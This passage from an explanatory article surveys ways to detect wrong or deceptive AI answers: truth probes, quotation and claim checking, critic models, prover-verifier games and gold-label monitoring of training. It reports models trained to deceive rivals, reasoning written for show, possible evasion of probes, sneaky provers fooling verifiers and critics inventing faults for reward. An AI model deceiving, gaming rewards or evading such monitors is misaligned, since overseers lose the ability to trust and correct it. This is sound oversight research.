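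A probe's AUROC can also be very low when the signal is strong. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

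With allies, the true bit and the answer that the game requires are always the same, so the labels can't show which of the two a probe has learned. With rivals they are always opposite, which means that for any one probe

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1

The first probe therefore detected the required answer almost perfectly. The second had about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals. A developer may not have such labelled conversations for a model whose deception is still undiscovered. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have detected a copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu's result shows that a probe can fail even when the model has the information, but a secret bit is much simpler than a subtle bug.

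Ordinary reinforcement learning can also disrupt probes. Jayabahu cites Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who trained four models with automatically checked rewards that never involved a probe. After training, the probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.376. Jayabahu also cites an estimate by Natarajan and colleagues (2026) that the prompts used to fit deception probes account for 71% of the variation in the probes' AUROC.

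Poor transfer is therefore the better-supported explanation for most of these failures. It would explain Wen's result on its own, though missing information probably contributed where the code had truncated the problem description. To test this directly, researchers could fit a probe to the RLHF-trained model's own correct and wrong programs, then apply it to new problems. They should report results separately for the wrong programs that evaluators accepted, because a detector most needs to catch these. Even if the probe scored well, it might have detected only a sign of difficulty rather than recognition of an error.

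### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

Part of the reasoning that a model writes before answering may contribute nothing to the answer. A probe for such passages might seem a natural way to catch reasoning written for show. In May 2026, Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, built one by interrupting the reasoning after each step and making the model answer at once. The first step at which this early answer was correct became the commitment point, and they labelled every later step as theatre. For reasoning with T steps and commitment at step c,

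share of theatre = (T − c)/(T − 1)

If the early answer first becomes correct at step 4 of 10, the share is 6/9, or 67%.

Probes trained on these labels had AUROCs of 0.924 to 0.991 on held-out reasoning from the same four kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and using software tools. Unlike Wen's probe, they learned from many examples of the behaviour they had to detect, so the two results don't conflict.

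They also miss convincing errors. If no early answer is correct, the whole chain counts as having no theatre. A model could settle on a wrong answer at the second step and defend it for eight more, and every step would be labelled harmless. In the programming task, theatre was associated with success. The third of solutions with the most theatre was correct about 33% of the time, compared with 9% for the third with the least. To look for convincing errors, researchers would have to define commitment by the model's own final answer, whether or not it is correct.

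Parekh and Goyal also used the probe in training, giving no reward to solutions it scored as mostly theatre. A model might learn to evade such a probe by changing its activations. To prevent this, they ran the probe on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new solutions, so the model in training could lower the probe's score only by writing different text.

The share of programming solutions with high theatre scores fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A separate model judge that was not given the scores also rated 73% of the reasoning as free of theatre, up from 49%. After training, the probe still identified theatre on fresh labels, with a perfect score compared with 0.928 originally, so the later cases may have been easier. In the final test, the model solved 24 of 131 programming problems, compared with 28 for a model trained without the probe.

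## Checking answers instead of judging how they sound

Most users can't read a model's activations, but they can compare its answer with evidence the model did not write, such as the source of a quotation, the result of running a program or a new search. Training a model for approval can make its wrong answers sound better, but it doesn't change this evidence. Checking reveals an error only if the user checks the part of the answer that contains it.

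### Quotations, citations and claims

Software can easily check whether a quotation appears in its source, and a developer can even make false quotations impossible. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) did this with GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answered questions from Google Search results. Once the model began a quotation, the system let it use only words from the retrieved page. Raters found the answer plausible and supported well enough by the quotation for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations.

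Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format of answering with a supporting quote encourages such answers. Hardly any page states that Red Bull does not give people wings, so there is little to quote in support of a true answer.

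Citations are harder to check because a failed search doesn't prove that a work doesn't exist. Naboulsi's checking model labeled some real works as fabricated for this reason. If a work does exist, someone must still open it to see whether it supports the claim. These checks are still needed when the model being checked can search a database. Naboulsi cites fabrication rates of 17–33% for commercial legal research tools that search case law before answering.

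Checking each claim separately also covers statements that have no citation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a model that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and rates each claim. The model repeated this process 50 times per sentence and took the most common overall rating, using the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority verdict of about five people.

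Combining human and model verdicts worked better. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people could see the search results and quotations the model had found. When people also saw the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the model too much. The search results and quotations stopped helping once people had more practice. The published figures imply that about 125 of the model's 236 errors were in sentences where its confidence was above 62%, which this method never sends to a person.

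### Genuine evidence that misleads

All these checks start from what the answer contains, so they can miss what it leaves out, as with the selective quotations about the Belphins. To catch an omission like that, a checker has to look for evidence against the answer and weigh it.

*AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, has a label for claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, including claims that are true but misleading. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports that every prototype of one fact-checking system scored close to zero at identifying claims with this label. Fewer than 7% of the training examples had the label, so the system had few to learn from.

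Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave judges the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected on both sides, so they did not have to search for it. Four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, still labeled 21.3–48.0% of 150 claims with conflicting evidence as simply supported or refuted, even though the prompt described the conflict label in detail and gave three examples of its use. When the prompt only named the labels, the rates rose to 59.3–64.4%.

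One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, so a confidence threshold would not have caught the mistake.

A separate question may help judges notice conflicting evidence. Xu started a fresh conversation and asked each judge whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two judges whose answers met the study's validity conditions reported a conflict in about two thirds of the claims where they had ignored it, and in fewer than 12% of the cases where they had correctly chosen a side. Asking the extra question takes little work, but the checker still has to find the opposing evidence, which Xu had supplied. The labels are also uncertain. AVeriTeC's annotators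 agreed fairly well overall, but the dataset's creators did not report their agreement on conflicting claims, and Xu did not complete an independent check.

### Critics and invented faults

A critic can look for errors without being told where they might be. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to imitate people's criticisms of summaries. With help from these critiques, people found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that other people wrote to mislead, they found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but they were also better critics. They did not clearly become as good at explaining flaws as at recognizing flawed answers, so a critic that reports no flaw may still be able to recognize that the answer is wrong.

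McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, recorded each bug, and then rated critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors paid to review the code, who typically spent 50 minutes on each program, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs. Longer critiques included more bugs of both kinds. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

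The critic also found problems in training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When second reviewers saw a critique that reported a problem, they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second reviewers without critiques. The gap overstates the critic's help because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have lowered ratings because they believed a false criticism.

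The way developers train a critic can lead it to invent faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains that a verifier rewarded only for giving a flawed proof the right score can earn full reward while pointing to faults that aren't there. The remedy is a second model that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. In *CAPE* (2025), a similar check reduced invented faults from 19% to 4%.

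*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes requiring critics to attach a "witness" to each objection, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier can check within a fixed budget. This is a good defence against critics that learn to win by rhetoric, as some did in debate training, because a forceful tone doesn't affect whether a program fails a test. The requirement suits code and mathematics better than disputes about emphasis.

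An answer may be wrong even if a critic finds no fault in it. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that accepts a proof only after it passes five checks, but gives no error rates for them. If each check independently missed a given error 20% of the time, only 0.03% of such errors would pass all five, but errors of a kind the verifier could never detect would always pass. Repeated checks also reject more correct proofs. If each check independently rejected 10% of correct proofs, only 59% would pass all five. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted research in economics, warns that an error shared by the model that proposes a result and the model that checks it would go undetected. A critic is therefore most useful when it is better than the judge at recognizing errors, as in Elasky and colleagues' successful debates.

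### Training answers to be checkable

A developer can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its mathematical solutions hard to follow, and that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking them. The team instead used a game in which a small verifier learns to recognize correct solutions and a large prover, in a helpful or a sneaky role, learns to convince it. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Both models started afresh in every round, and only the verifier's growing mixture of training solutions carried over.

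For each problem, let V' be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for solutions in that role. The reward is

−1 if V' is zero or less

V' if V' is positive and the solution fits the role

−V' if V' is positive and the solution does not fit the role

In the helpful role, a more convincing wrong solution receives a larger penalty once its score is far enough above average. Ordinary RLHF has no such penalty, because it rewards any answer that the reward model scores highly, even a wrong one.

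OpenAI gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then calculated 5 times 9 as 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the third-round answer is correct, so a calculator would catch only the first-round error.

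As the rounds progressed, people checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they found these solutions as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of the solutions were correct. People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Training with the game improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. It also needed a known answer for every training problem and a verifier of suitable size. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions remained difficult to read.

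Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by first training a solver for correctness, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The translator lost reward for being convincing when the solver was wrong. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. That baseline was unusually weak, perhaps because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee also had no human evaluators, so their experiment shows that translation can preserve accuracy but not that people find the translated solutions easier to check.

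Other work has changed the verifier or the measure of legibility. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes "self-proving" models, which must convince a fixed, hand-written verifier each time they answer. This protects better than a learned verifier, but only works if someone can write down the rules for checking. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue a stronger model's unfinished reasoning. This measures how easy the reasoning is to use, not whether a false version would be caught.

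### Judging answers with and without explanations

A developer can adapt the JUPE comparison to their own model by having evaluators judge each answer with and without its explanation. Model judges can see the two versions in separate conversations. People would remember the first version, so different people should judge each one. With gold labels, the developer can then calculate

benefit of explanation = change in acceptance of correct answers − change in acceptance of wrong answers

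If explanations raise acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 85% and of wrong ones from 40% to 45%, the benefit is 25 − 5 = 20 points. If acceptance of wrong answers rises to 75% instead, the benefit is 25 − 35 = −10 points. In the JUPE tests, plain explanations raised acceptance by 10.7 points for correct answers and 12.7 for wrong ones, a benefit of −2. When acceptance starts near 100%, it has little room to rise, so changes in d' give a fairer comparison. Repeating the test after training shows whether the model's explanations have become less helpful to evaluators.

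A large change in the verdict on one answer does not prove that the answer is wrong, because the correct answer to a hard question may look implausible until a sound explanation supplies the missing step. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and JUPE's changes represent answers that the judge accepts only with an explanation. About 8.6 correct answers and 2.5 wrong ones would then change from rejected to accepted. About 23% of these would be wrong, barely more than the 20% among all answers. A small change does not prove that an answer is correct either, because the judge may have accepted a wrong answer from the start.

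The test doubles the number of verdicts and, like JUPE, misses a model that has learned to choose more plausible errors.

### Watching a training run with gold labels

A developer who wants to know whether training is making errors more convincing can set aside some questions with gold labels and never use them for the reward. At intervals, evaluators judge the model's answers without knowing which version wrote them, and the developer tracks the share of wrong answers they accept. The number of wrong answers needed from each version is roughly

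n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the false positive rates before and after training. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a rise from 30% to 48%, about what Wen and colleagues found in programming,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.0324 ≈ 111

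The developer therefore needs about 110 wrong answers from each version. Detecting a smaller rise takes far more, and an accurate model must answer many questions to produce enough errors.

| Rise in false positive rate | Wrong answers per version | Questions if 60% of answers are right | Questions if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 48% | 110 | 280 | 1,100 |
| 30% to 40% | 350 | 880 | 3,500 |
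| 30% to 35% | 1,370 | 3,400 | 13,700 |

Collecting 220 verdicts would take about 37 hours at the ten minutes per program that Wen's evaluators had, and more than 180 hours at the 50 minutes that McAleese's contractors typically spent. The formula assumes independent verdicts on different answers, so asking five people about the same 22 errors would not be enough. Testing at ten checkpoints gives ten chances of a false alarm. Using a stricter 0.5% level for each test would correct for this but raise the requirement from 110 to about 190 wrong answers.

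Evaluators should also judge some correct answers, to show whether they have simply become more lenient. Training can also remove errors that are easy to spot and leave those that were always hard to spot. Comparing only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, as Wen's team did, reduces this problem. A developer who uses the results to choose a checkpoint needs fresh questions for the final measurement, because choosing the best score is itself a form of optimization.

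Tracking accuracy alone is cheaper because it requires no evaluators. Kirchner and colleagues did this in separate runs that rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. They measured accuracy against the known answers and stopped each round when it fell below 20%. The verifier's score alone would not have revealed the collapse. But tracking accuracy would have given little warning in Wen's experiment, where accuracy barely changed while people accepted many more of the errors.

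### When there is no answer key

Many tasks have no gold labels, but a developer can create known errors by planting them, as McAleese's contractors did. The contractors made the bugs subtler by checking that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Planted errors show how well evaluators and critics find faults of that kind, but not how convincing the model's own errors have become, because the person who planted them was not trained to win the evaluators' approval. They may also make a critic look better than it is, since raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs but only 63% of the time on natural ones.

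Developers can instead pay experts to carefully check whether each answer in a small sample is correct. The experts have to label the whole sample because no one knows in advance which answers are wrong. For a model that is right 90% of the time, detecting even the large rise in the example takes about 1,100 labels per version. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training models to give answers that are easy to check, using problems with known answers, will carry over to other subjects, but they have not tested this.

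Some questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, have no agreed answer, so checkers can't track a false positive rate. They can still look for false statistics in a model's arguments and for relevant studies the model left out.
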